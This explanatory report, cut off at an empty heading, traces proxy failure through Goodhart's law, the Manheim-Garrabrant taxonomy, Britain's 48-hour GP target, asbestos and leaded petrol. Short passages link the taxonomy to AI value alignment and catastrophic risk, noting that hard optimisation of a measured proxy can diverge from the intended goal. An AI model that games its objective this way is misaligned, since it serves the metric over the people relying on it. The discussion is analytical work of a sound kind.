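# How reasonable-looking objectives have caused serious harm: historical cases from engineering, medicine, public policy and business

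## What is a proxy objective, and how can a sensible one do harm?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue because the thing they want is hard to measure. Schools aim at examination marks because nobody can observe learning directly. A builder chooses a material that passed a fire test because he can't wait for a real fire to see how it performs, and a doctor treats a blood reading because survival takes years to observe. Engineering, medicine, public policy and business all rely on proxies, which usually work well enough. But people have also injured or killed others by meeting a proxy objective that looked reasonable.

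The *goal* is what the people setting an objective want, whether or not they can measure it. A *proxy* is a simpler or more measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy becomes a *target* once someone has to achieve it or earns money by achieving it, or once it is built into a machine. In this report, *proxy failure* means that pursuing the proxy leaves people further from the goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) proposed the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, but they use it for any divergence between proxy and goal. By their definition, a school shows proxy failure if its marks rise faster than its pupils' knowledge, whereas the narrower definition used here requires that the pupils end up worse taught.

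People can rarely aim at the goal itself. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two reasons: information about long-term outcomes arrives too late for the decision, and collecting more of it uses up limited resources. The editors of a scientific journal, for example, would like to know whether other laboratories can repeat a result, but they have to accept or reject the article before anyone can find out.

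In the early 2000s the British government wanted patients to see a general practitioner (GP) without a long wait. It is hard to measure whether people see a doctor when they need one, so the government used a proxy, how soon a practice could offer an appointment, and set the limit at 48 hours. Practices that met the limit received extra money, according to Digital Health's *MP's website checks two-day GP target*. In Hansard (2003), the record of parliamentary debates, the health minister John Hutton reports that practices could offer 86% of patients an appointment within two working days, up from 51% in 1997.

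Then patients complained that they could not book for the following week. Ward's *The patient will see you now* described practices that took bookings only on the day or the day before. Anyone who wanted a later date had to ring back, and so could not plan time off work. *Patients ‘guaranteed’ advance GP bookings* reported that a survey of 117,000 people by the Healthcare Commission, an inspectorate, found that 30% could not book more than three days ahead. The Independent's *Targets for GPs to see patients within 48 hours may be scrapped* reported that the government's remedy was to pay GPs for seeing patients on the day the patient asked for. The target had not accounted for patients who wanted to choose a later day. It probably improved access for someone with a sudden fever but made it worse for someone arranging a routine visit around a job.

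### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them adopted an intermediate target, the growth of a monetary aggregate (the total of cash and certain kinds of bank deposit). Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, looked back on the episode in an encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). He would have expected some weakening of these relationships after the oil shock and the property boom of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

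At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a joke and had only limited evidence for it. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) called sterling M3, the preferred British measure of the money supply, the prime example. The magazine joked that M3 would become reliable again because the Chancellor had now given it a target nobody would heed. The serious point is that a target distorts a measure only when people try to hit it.

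Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had come to a similar view of social statistics such as crime figures, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks he did so first. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was school tests, which he thought were a fair guide to achievement under ordinary teaching. Once teachers taught for the score, he argued, the tests lost that value and the teaching suffered too.

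The wording most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a phrase that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

These sayings make different claims, though they are often treated as one law. Goodhart predicted that a correlation a policymaker relies on will tend to fail. The central bank can then no longer use it as a guide, but whether inflation ends up higher is a separate matter. Campbell's version includes harm, since the schooling or policing itself gets worse. Strathern's is the most sweeping, with no "tend to" or "the more", but it covers only the measure, which can go bad in her sense while the goal improves. Campbell's version is the most useful for explaining how people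 came to be hurt, though he had social statistics in mind, not building materials or engines.

### Four routes to harm

None of these sayings explains in any detail how the damage happens. It can happen in at least four ways. In the simplest, the objective leaves out something people care about, and damage to that thing is an *omitted harm*. Asbestos, for example, met the demand for heat resistance very well, but its dust caused fatal diseases in people who breathed it.

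A measure may also correlate with the goal without causing it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. The students then ask questions that disrupt learning.

Tests cause another problem when they differ from *deployment*, the release of a product, rule or system into general use. For example, a small, flat sample of a panel can survive a laboratory flame even though a wall of the same panels, fixed to a tower with an air gap behind them, can burn fiercely.

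People can also raise the measured number by means that do not serve the goal, which is called *gaming*. John and colleagues recount that when French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty on rat tails in 1902, some residents bred rats for their tails and released the rats when the bounty ended.

### How the routes compare with Manheim and Garrabrant's variants

Several later works use a different fourfold division. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. It uses "regulator" to mean anyone who steers a system by a metric. The regulator has a goal G but can act only on a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

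A *regressional* effect arises whenever the metric is imperfect, because choosing a high M selects for lucky error as well as for G. In the simplest model M = G + ε, where ε is random noise. Suppose that G and ε are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Then the average value of G among cases that measure m is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate who scores 6 is worth about 3 on average, and one who scores 4 is worth about 2. An employer who hires the candidate who scored 6 will be somewhat disappointed but has still chosen correctly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest variant to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can adjust for the noise.

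*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows an exception. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good cases, and among the top values of M, a higher score goes with a lower G. Otherwise, noise makes results less good than people hoped but far from harmful, and none of the four routes corresponds to this effect.

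An *extremal* effect arises when selection pushes M into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that was good only across the observed range, or the system itself may behave differently past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so that readings at the top of its scale go with more damage than the usual rule predicts. This is the effect closest to the gap between test and use, but the match is loose, because a test can differ from use when neither is extreme. For example, a two-year trial cannot reveal a disease with a *latency* (the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm) of thirty years, even at an ordinary dose.

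In a *causal* effect, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the marks without teaching anyone anything. This overlaps with the route in which a measure goes with the goal without causing it, but the two are not identical, because the regulator in a causal effect need not have misunderstood anything. Someone who builds a great many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind by building them. Manheim and Garrabrant also require an intervention. If a regulator mistakes a correlation for a cause but only selects among existing cases, they classify the result as a regressional or an extremal effect.

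An *adversarial* effect needs a second party with goals of its own. That party may know which metric the regulator will use and arrange for high scores to serve its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category. Or the regulator may create the problem by attaching a reward to the metric. They call this a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes. These two categories cover most of the ways people respond to a metric, though "adversarial" is a strong word for some of them, such as the receptionist telling a patient to ring back on Thursday. John and colleagues put "gamed" in quotation marks for a similar reason, since people may simply be responding rationally to an incentive, and they argue that proxy failure does not require intentions at all.

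Omission fits this scheme worst, because each variant describes a relationship between M and G that held and then failed. A fireproof material that poisons people still resists fire as well as it did in the laboratory, but M never included the poisoning. The scheme covers this case awkwardly, if one counts the poisoning as part of G and treats its absence from M as noise, or as what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Noise is a poor description because an omitted harm is often systematic rather than random, increasing with every extra tonne sold.

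*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk that draws on the same taxonomy, cautions that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that harder optimisation does not always make results worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. The mechanisms do mean, however, that the policy with the highest M may not have the highest G, even if M and G rose together in past data. A proxy therefore needs checking under the pressures it will meet in use.

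### What counts as a case

Almost any disaster can be loosely described as proxy failure, because someone was always pursuing some objective. A stricter test has three conditions. The objective must have been defensible when people set it, given what they could have known. They must have met it, or reported that they had. And the harm must be documented, for instance by a trial, an inquiry or a count of deaths, not just inferred from theory.

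The words "or reported that they had" matter because officials who set a target often want to show success. Goodhart observed that, to claim success, they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate. The GP target raised, on a small scale, the question of whether a target had been met or only reported as met. The Department of Health said that 87% of patients saw a GP within 48 hours, but Digital Health reported the objection that the figures missed people who never got through on the telephone. The target still passes the test as a mild case, since it inconvenienced patients who wanted to book ahead and a large survey recorded this.

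Proxy failure differs from plain error, fraud and the pursuit of a bad goal. If an engineer miscalculates a load and the bridge falls, the bridge never met its objective, and better arithmetic would have saved it. Proxy failure can happen even when the arithmetic is perfect. In fraud, someone knows that the reported number is false or breaks the rules to obtain it. With a bad goal, people want something harmful, and their measure helps them get it.

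Real cases mix these. Wells Fargo, an American bank, used cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a measure of long-term customer relationships, which was sensible enough. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that managers then put staff under intense pressure, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Those employees committed fraud, but the target gave them the motive. Calling it simply fraud would not explain why so many people did the same thing at once.

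A bad proxy can also be hard to distinguish from a bad goal, because an organisation does not always have a single goal. Manheim lists incoherent goals among the causes of failing metrics, because the members of a committee may want such different things that no single number tracks them all. An objective that was defensible when a company adopted it may also stop being defensible when the first medical reports of harm arrive, and a firm that reads them and keeps selling has moved from proxy failure towards something worse. When each party learned of the harm therefore matters nearly as much as the harm itself.

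## Why did asbestos, chosen to protect people from heat and fire, kill so many?

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and do not burn. Companies began mining it at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Within twenty years, manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history published by the European Environment Agency.

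Asbestos met a real need, because fires killed many people in theatres, homes and ships. A writer in 1919 put the deaths in the world's theatre fires of the 1870s and 1880s at 2,216 and claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of the victims. *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* (2011), a review of what American officials knew and when, describes how cities and fire-safety bodies came to recommend or require the material. The US military required it for much of the twentieth century and told suppliers what percentage of asbestos their insulation, gaskets and packing had to contain. An Iowa-class battleship carried nearly 465 long tons of thermal insulation.

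The goal was to keep people safe, and resistance to heat was used as a proxy for safety. The Navy's suppliers had a target even less closely tied to safety, because they had to deliver a percentage of a named mineral. A supplier with a safer insulator could not have met that target, however well the product resisted fire. Asbestos met all these requirements and was also cheap and light. Nobody had set a requirement for the air people would breathe while sawing it.

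### What the fibres do in the lungs

An asbestos fibre just large enough to see is about 40 microns across and consists of some two million finer fibrils, which come loose when someone cuts or rubs the material. Fibres less than about 3 microns across can travel deep into the lungs. Some of the body's cells swallow dust and carry it away, but they cannot enclose a fibre much longer than themselves. Many asbestos fibres also hardly dissolve, so they can stay in the lungs for decades and inflame the tissue around them. The tissue scars and stiffens, which makes the person short of breath. This disease is called asbestosis. The fibres also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Researchers still do not fully understand how a fibre makes a cell cancerous.

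Asbestos is dangerous because of the shape and durability of its fibres, not their resistance to heat. Manufacturers can make mineral wool and glass fibre that insulate well enough but are too thick, or break down too quickly in the body, to cause cancer in the same way. So protecting people from fire did not require this harm. In 1900 nobody could have specified how long a fibre should last in human tissue, but people already knew that the dust made workers ill.

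### Warnings from 1898 to 1964

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos work was one of four dusty trades with an easily demonstrated danger to health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that some old hands in any unhealthy trade seem to thrive, and that only reliable comparisons of death rates or health could prove the injury. She did not have the time or the means to make those comparisons.

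A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibre. The man said that ten people had been working in that room when he arrived and that only he was still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial disease in 1906, adding that he had only the patient's word for it. Nobody checked the man's account, though it concerned only nine deaths at one factory. Murray also told the inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, so the disease was less likely to occur. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos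 workers.

The first proper health study came thirty years after Deane's report. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, an engineering inspector, examined data on 363 British asbestos workers in 1928 and 1929. About a quarter had asbestosis. They found no cases among workers with less than four years in the job, but 66% of those with twenty years or more had the disease. Even that figure was probably too low, because they looked only at people still at work, and some of the sickest had already left.

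Evidence on cancer took longer to emerge. German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer and began compensating workers for it in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll in 1953 to study deaths among its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years where they were likely to breathe asbestos dust. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from national death rates, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. In 1955 he estimated their average risk at about ten times that of the general population.

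Far less exposure turned out to be enough to cause mesothelioma. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases of this very rare tumour in South Africa. The patients included housewives, cattle herders and an insurance agent, and at first few of them seemed to have any connection with asbestos. The doctors then asked where each had lived as a child. One was an accountant who had grown up near an asbestos mill, played on its waste dumps and left the district at seven. His only later contact with the industry was auditing a mine's books, and he died in 1957 at about 35. By the time the paper went to press, the doctors had 47 cases and had found a possible link with blue asbestos in 45 of them.

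In New York, an asbestos company refused to let the physician Irving Selikoff see its records, so he used the trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with twenty years or more in the trade, 339 had asbestosis. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, also traced 632 insulation workers over two decades. Cancer of the lung or its lining killed 45 of them, compared with an expected 6.6. The men installed finished asbestos products in buildings rather than making them, and the researchers described their exposure as "relatively light" and intermittent.

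### The latency lacuna

A much larger study had suggested the opposite. Near the end of the Second World War, doctors and hygienists working for the US Navy X-rayed 1,074 men who covered ships' pipes with asbestos, and found asbestosis in three. They concluded in 1946 that pipe covering was "a relatively safe occupation". But all three men had been doing it for more than twenty years. The risk should have been judged by the share of men with twenty years' service who had the disease, a figure Merewether and Price had published for factory workers sixteen years earlier.

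Later data showed that a survey of newer workers could have revealed little of the harm. In *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*, Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman followed 17,800 men from 1967 to 1976. They found little increase in deaths from cancer or asbestosis within the first 15 to 19 years of work. Lung cancer peaked 30 to 35 years after a man started work, asbestosis at 40 to 45 years, and mesothelioma later still. A man who joined a shipyard in 1942 would most likely have looked healthy in 1946, even if he later died of asbestos disease.

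Gee and Greenberg call the resulting gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory installs better fans in 1933 and lung cancer takes at least twenty years to appear. The first evidence about the new conditions arrives in 1953. By then the factory has changed again, and its managers can truthfully say that the sick men breathed the dust of 1933. Evidence about the air of 1953 will arrive in the 1970s, when the managers can say the same thing again. Anyone can make this argument at any date, whether or not the current dust is dangerous, so it is not evidence of safety.

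Few of the men in Doll's study had spent twenty years under the improved conditions, so he could not tell how dangerous those conditions were. At a conference in New York in 1964, researchers said a newer study of the Rochdale workers supported the view that the specific hazards to life had possibly been "completely eliminated". Selikoff and the British Factory Department found no such fall in disease, mainly because they included people who used asbestos products as well as people who made them.

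Such claims treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. A clean result, in which a study finds no harm, supports safety only to the extent that the study would have detected harm if it existed. Suppose a study has probability p of detecting a real hazard and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the substance is hazardous by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of their earlier value. For a cancer that takes decades to appear, p is close to zero after five years, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

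Healthy survivors made asbestos seem safer than it was. The Turner Brothers company doctor visited Canadian asbestos mines in 1952 and came back assured that many men over 70 were still working there, "active and vigorous". When David Gee toured British plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the factory's annual party. Those pensioners were poor evidence of safety because they did not include the men who had died. Deane had warned against inferring safety from survivors in 1898.

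Researchers can forecast disease sooner by measuring the asbestos people have inhaled before they fall ill. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports fibre counts in lung samples. Men born in 1940–44 had about 62 fibres per milligram, and men born in 1985–89 had 0.5. Younger men have had fewer years to inhale fibres, but that would hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. The counts cover only amphiboles, the family that includes blue and brown asbestos, so they are a poor guide to exposure to white asbestos, or chrysotile. They can forecast disease only because enough people in earlier generations have died to show the risk that goes with a given count.

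### Rules that covered the wrong people and the wrong disease

In 1931, Merewether and Price's study led Britain to adopt the world's first regulations on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. The regulations applied only to certain processes in factories that made asbestos goods, so they did not protect people who used the goods, such as the laggers who wrapped pipes and boilers in insulation. Enforcement was weak even inside the factories, with two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

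The 1931 regulations left out many people exposed to asbestos, as *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos* (Newhouse and Thompson, 1965) shows. Newhouse and Thompson reconstructed the working and home lives of 76 mesothelioma patients from the London Hospital. Thirty-one had worked with asbestos, but only ten of those had held jobs that the regulations covered. Another nine, typically wives who had washed their husbands' overalls, had lived with an asbestos worker. Of the 36 with no contact at work or at home, 11 had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, compared with 5 of 67 similar patients with other diseases.

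One of the men spent two months of 1941, in his mid-teens, making filters for air-raid gas masks, a job the regulations did not cover. He died in 1959, and his widow had never known about the job.

The figure of ten in 31 measures how much of the danger the regulations covered, not how well they worked where they applied. They took effect in 1933, and 11 of the 18 patients from the main factory had started work before then. But the regulations left out much of the danger, and researchers neglected it too. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later called the focus on factories instead of users a "stupid mistake".

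The US limit on dust was based only on the risk of asbestosis. In 1938 doctors at the US Public Health Service studied 541 textile workers and found only three cases of asbestosis, all doubtful, where the air held fewer than five million dust particles per cubic foot. They proposed that level as a tentative threshold until better data came in. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, adopted it in 1946 and reaffirmed it in 1964, nine years after Doll's paper on lung cancer. E. L. Schall, a health official in New Jersey, objected in 1965 that the limit covered no other disease. He also pointed out that it counted all the dust in the air, so the same reading could mean a lot of asbestos or very little.

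Five million particles per cubic foot corresponds to roughly 30 asbestos fibres per millilitre of air. Britain's 1969 limit was much stricter, at 2 fibres per millilitre, but the officials who set it took no account of lung cancer or mesothelioma. They meant it to prevent asbestosis, yet Peto later told a government inquiry that about one worker in ten would develop the disease at that level. Britain had no comparable standard for the air the general public breathed until the late 1980s, when the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, recommended 0.1 fibres per millilitre, the lowest concentration an optical microscope could detect.

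The dust limits were therefore a poor proxy too. People judged workers' health by dust counts, as they had once judged safety by heat resistance, and neither measure accounted for cancer. Less dust is better than more, so the limits themselves did not make anyone worse off. They did harm when people took compliance for safety, because if a factory was within the limit, its managers then had no obvious reason to investigate further.

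### Ignorance and concealment

Doctors and scientists had honest reasons for some of the delay in recognising the danger. Tuberculosis and pneumonia were common and made asbestosis hard to recognise. As smoking spread, it caused more lung cancer, which made the cases due to asbestos harder to pick out. Later studies found that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. A leading American textbook on industrial hygiene, published in 1948, did not mention cancer in connection with asbestos, and scientists rarely ran long-term animal studies before the 1950s.

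Firms also hid what they learned. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress Doll's findings. The industry had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Three in-house investigations found no sign of lung cancer among asbestos workers in the Rochdale district, but the company doctor admitted his knowledge of statistics was "nil". Industry cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes.

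But concealment cannot explain the whole delay. Doll published despite the directors' opposition, and anyone could read Wagner's 1960 paper and Selikoff's 1964 paper. Yet asbestos imports into what is now the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s. The British government took about thirty years after Doll's paper to accept lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease, and then compensated only people who also had asbestosis.

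The US Navy knew asbestos was dangerous and kept using it. In 1941 the head of its preventive medicine division told the Navy's Surgeon General he was certain that "we are not protecting the men as we should". The Navy mostly responded with respirators, ventilation and advice to wet the material. But in 1944, when Philip Drinker, a Harvard engineer advising the government, passed on shipyard workers' complaints about dust, an official replied that the insulation repelled water and could not be applied satisfactorily when moist. Twenty years later, at the Boston yard, two men stripping asbestos from a ship's boilers wore respirators, but most of the crew and tradesmen around them had none.

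*Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* concludes that the Navy tried to protect its people. That overall conclusion calls for caution because the review drew partly on documents that manufacturers had produced in lawsuits, where a supplier benefits from showing that its customer knew the risks. Still, the memos it quotes show that senior medical staff were worried.

On this record, choosing asbestos was defensible in 1880. By 1930 it was defensible only if users strictly controlled the dust wherever people cut or removed the material, which hardly anyone did. After 1964, with all three diseases well documented, most uses are hard to defend.

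### Fires prevented and lives lost

*The Lancet*, a British medical journal, still disagreed in 1967, arguing that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Nobody can count the fires that never spread, so any comparison is rough. If the 1919 estimate is right, asbestos could have prevented about 105 theatre deaths a year worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s. In the mid-1990s British officials estimated that asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone. Counting ships, homes and car brakes would raise the number of lives saved, perhaps by a lot, so these figures do not settle whether asbestos saved more people than it killed.

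It also assumes that the alternative to asbestos was no insulation. Many American oil refineries were using mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1952 American officials considered ending the stockpile of brown asbestos because glass fibre could replace it in some insulation, but the Navy said it still needed large quantities. By the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses. For the later decades, asbestos should therefore be credited only with stopping fires that mineral wool would not have stopped, and there were probably few of those. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 people. The country expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030.

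Asbestos kept its advantage partly because its price didn't include the cost of the disease it caused. Turner Brothers' annual profit peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while the widow of a worker with asbestosis might receive £1 a week under compensation terms that had barely changed since the 1930s.

### Bans

Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999, and more than 50 countries now have one. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) puts deaths from exposure at work at more than 200,000 a year, based on estimates for 2016, or over 70% of all deaths from work-related cancers. Because asbestos diseases develop slowly, people will go on dying for decades after their countries stop using the material.

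The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck it down in 1991. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule against the remaining uses of chrysotile. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists these uses as certain gaskets, vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks and the diaphragms in plants that make chlorine. Companies have between months and years to comply, depending on the use. *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* (Borst, 2025) reports that the EPA, under a new administration, said in June 2025 it would delay and review the rule, but dropped that plan three weeks later.

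The Fifth Circuit heard the lawsuits against the EPA's asbestos ban on 1 June 2026. Industry lawyers argued that the ban went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. Borst (2026) reports in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* that the judges asked almost entirely about standing, meaning whether any of the challengers had shown an injury that entitled them to sue. On 19 November the court dismissed every challenge for lack of standing. The ban therefore remains in place, but the judges did not rule on whether it is lawful. Engelhardt (2026) notes in the court's opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits.

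Two firefighters' unions were among the challengers who wanted a wider ban. One cited federal data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population. According to Gelman, the court described the union's claim of increased risk as vague conjecture.

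## Could trials have revealed the harm from leaded petrol and CFCs?

Asbestos had been on sale for half a century before anyone properly studied the people who worked with it. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were developed in a company's laboratory, and the company could have tested them before selling them. Thomas Midgley, an engineer turned chemist at General Motors, worked on both. In 1921 he found that a lead compound fixed a fault in petrol engines, and in 1928 he and two colleagues chose a CFC as a safe refrigerant. Both products did what he wanted, but leaded petrol spread a poison along busy roads, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light.

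### How lead stopped engine knock

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. As the flame spreads, it further compresses and heats the unburned mixture. If that mixture gets hot enough, it ignites by itself, and a pressure wave strikes the metal with a knock. Knock wastes power and can wreck the engine.

It also limits how hard the piston can squeeze the mixture, which matters because higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel. In an idealised engine, the fraction of heat that becomes work is

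1 − r^(1 − γ),

where r is the compression ratio (the volume of the mixture before squeezing divided by the volume after) and γ is about 1.4 for air. Raising r from 4 to 8 raises the fraction from 43% to 56%. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but they gain in the same way.

Tetraethyl lead suppressed engine knock at a dilution of about one part in a thousand. The molecule breaks down in the hot cylinder, and its lead forms fine oxide particles that remove the reactive fragments needed for self-ignition. The oxide would have fouled the engine if it had stayed there, so the makers added a bromine compound that, by design, carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

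General Motors wanted powerful engines that used less fuel, at a time when many Americans feared that oil would run out. As a proxy for this goal, it used whether an engine ran without knocking at high compression. That was a sound guide to engine performance, but it did not measure what came out of the exhaust.

Lead was one of several remedies for engine knock. Midgley knew that ethanol also worked, and in 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30% alcohol. Benzene made from coal was another option. Either had to make up a substantial share of the fuel, and General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead but could not control alcohol in the same way. Refiners could also improve the petrol itself, as they later did. Lead was the cheapest choice in the early 1920s and the most profitable for its owners, who told the public that no alternative existed.

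### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead might be "a serious menace to the public health". The first leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

In October 1924, five men who made the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died after convulsions, and dozens more went to hospital. Their colleagues already called the place where they worked the "looney gas building". Cosmos' *Pioneering doctor was against lead in petrol* quotes a supervisor telling the press: "These men probably went insane because they worked too hard." Other workers had died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey.

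The workers who died at Bayway had handled the concentrated lead additive, so their deaths did not show that exhaust fumes would harm pedestrians. The evidence on exhaust came mainly from a US Bureau of Mines study, which General Motors had paid for. The Bureau had exposed animals to exhaust for some months and reported, days after the Bayway deaths, that it saw no danger to the public. In May 1925 The World, a New York newspaper, reported critics' complaints that the tests were inadequate and open to outside influence. One of the critics was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. In a letter that February, he had asked for a commission to investigate "at the earliest possible date", because New York's Public Health Council had just in effect approved leaded petrol (Henderson, 1925).

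The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. Frank Howard of Standard Oil told the meeting that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the world's oil. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* recounts that Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, and Midgley defended it too.

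Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, argued that lead differs from most poisons because small doses add up. She had evidence for this from a study that she had persuaded lead manufacturers to fund. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the study found that lead builds up in bone and other tissue and leaves the body slowly. She also thought that wherever people work with lead, someone eventually falls ill, even under strict supervision. A factory could supervise its workers, but, she asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged the chemists to find a substitute for lead.

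A month earlier, Henderson had predicted more specifically that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He was right about both the harm and how late it would be detected.

### A study of 252 men

After the conference, a committee of seven experts had until January 1926 to report. Their investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage hands who used leaded petrol, others who used ordinary petrol, and workers from trades with a known lead hazard. The drivers who used leaded petrol showed no definite signs of having absorbed lead after about two years. Garage hands who worked with leaded petrol had somewhat more lead in their bodies than those who did not, though far less than men in the lead trades.

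The committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that rules governed its production and handling. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-ethyl Lead Investigation* left it to each state to adopt such rules. Sales resumed in 1926.

The committee was more open about the study's limits than the companies that later relied on it. It warned that conditions might become very different if leaded petrol became widely used, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease. It asked the government to continue the research, but the government did not, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the subject.

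The study's failure to find harm therefore deserved little weight. It tested working men for recognisable lead poisoning after two years' exposure, in cities where few cars yet burned the fuel. It had almost no chance of detecting the harms shown by later evidence, which are slight losses of intelligence in small children and heart disease in old age.

### Kehoe's rule

At the conference, Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati who advised Ethyl, stated the industry's principle. He said that a product as valuable as leaded petrol should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions", but that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Historians use the term "Kehoe paradigm" for the principle that a useful product stays on sale until someone demonstrates harm.

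The rule has some merit, because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every respect, and a regulator who insisted on proof would block many good products. Opinions about new technology are also often wrong. But the rule works only if someone competent, with no stake in the answer, looks for the harm. Kehoe was the main person looking, and the company that sold the additive was paying him.

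Widespread use also made harm harder to demonstrate, because it left researchers without unexposed people to compare with the exposed. Kehoe wanted to know how much lead a person would carry without modern industry, so he tested villagers in Mexico. He found lead in them and concluded that it was a natural part of the body, but the villagers used lead-glazed pottery. It was not until 1965 that the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the ordinary American carried about a hundred times the natural amount, a level doctors had considered normal.

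### How much damage lead did

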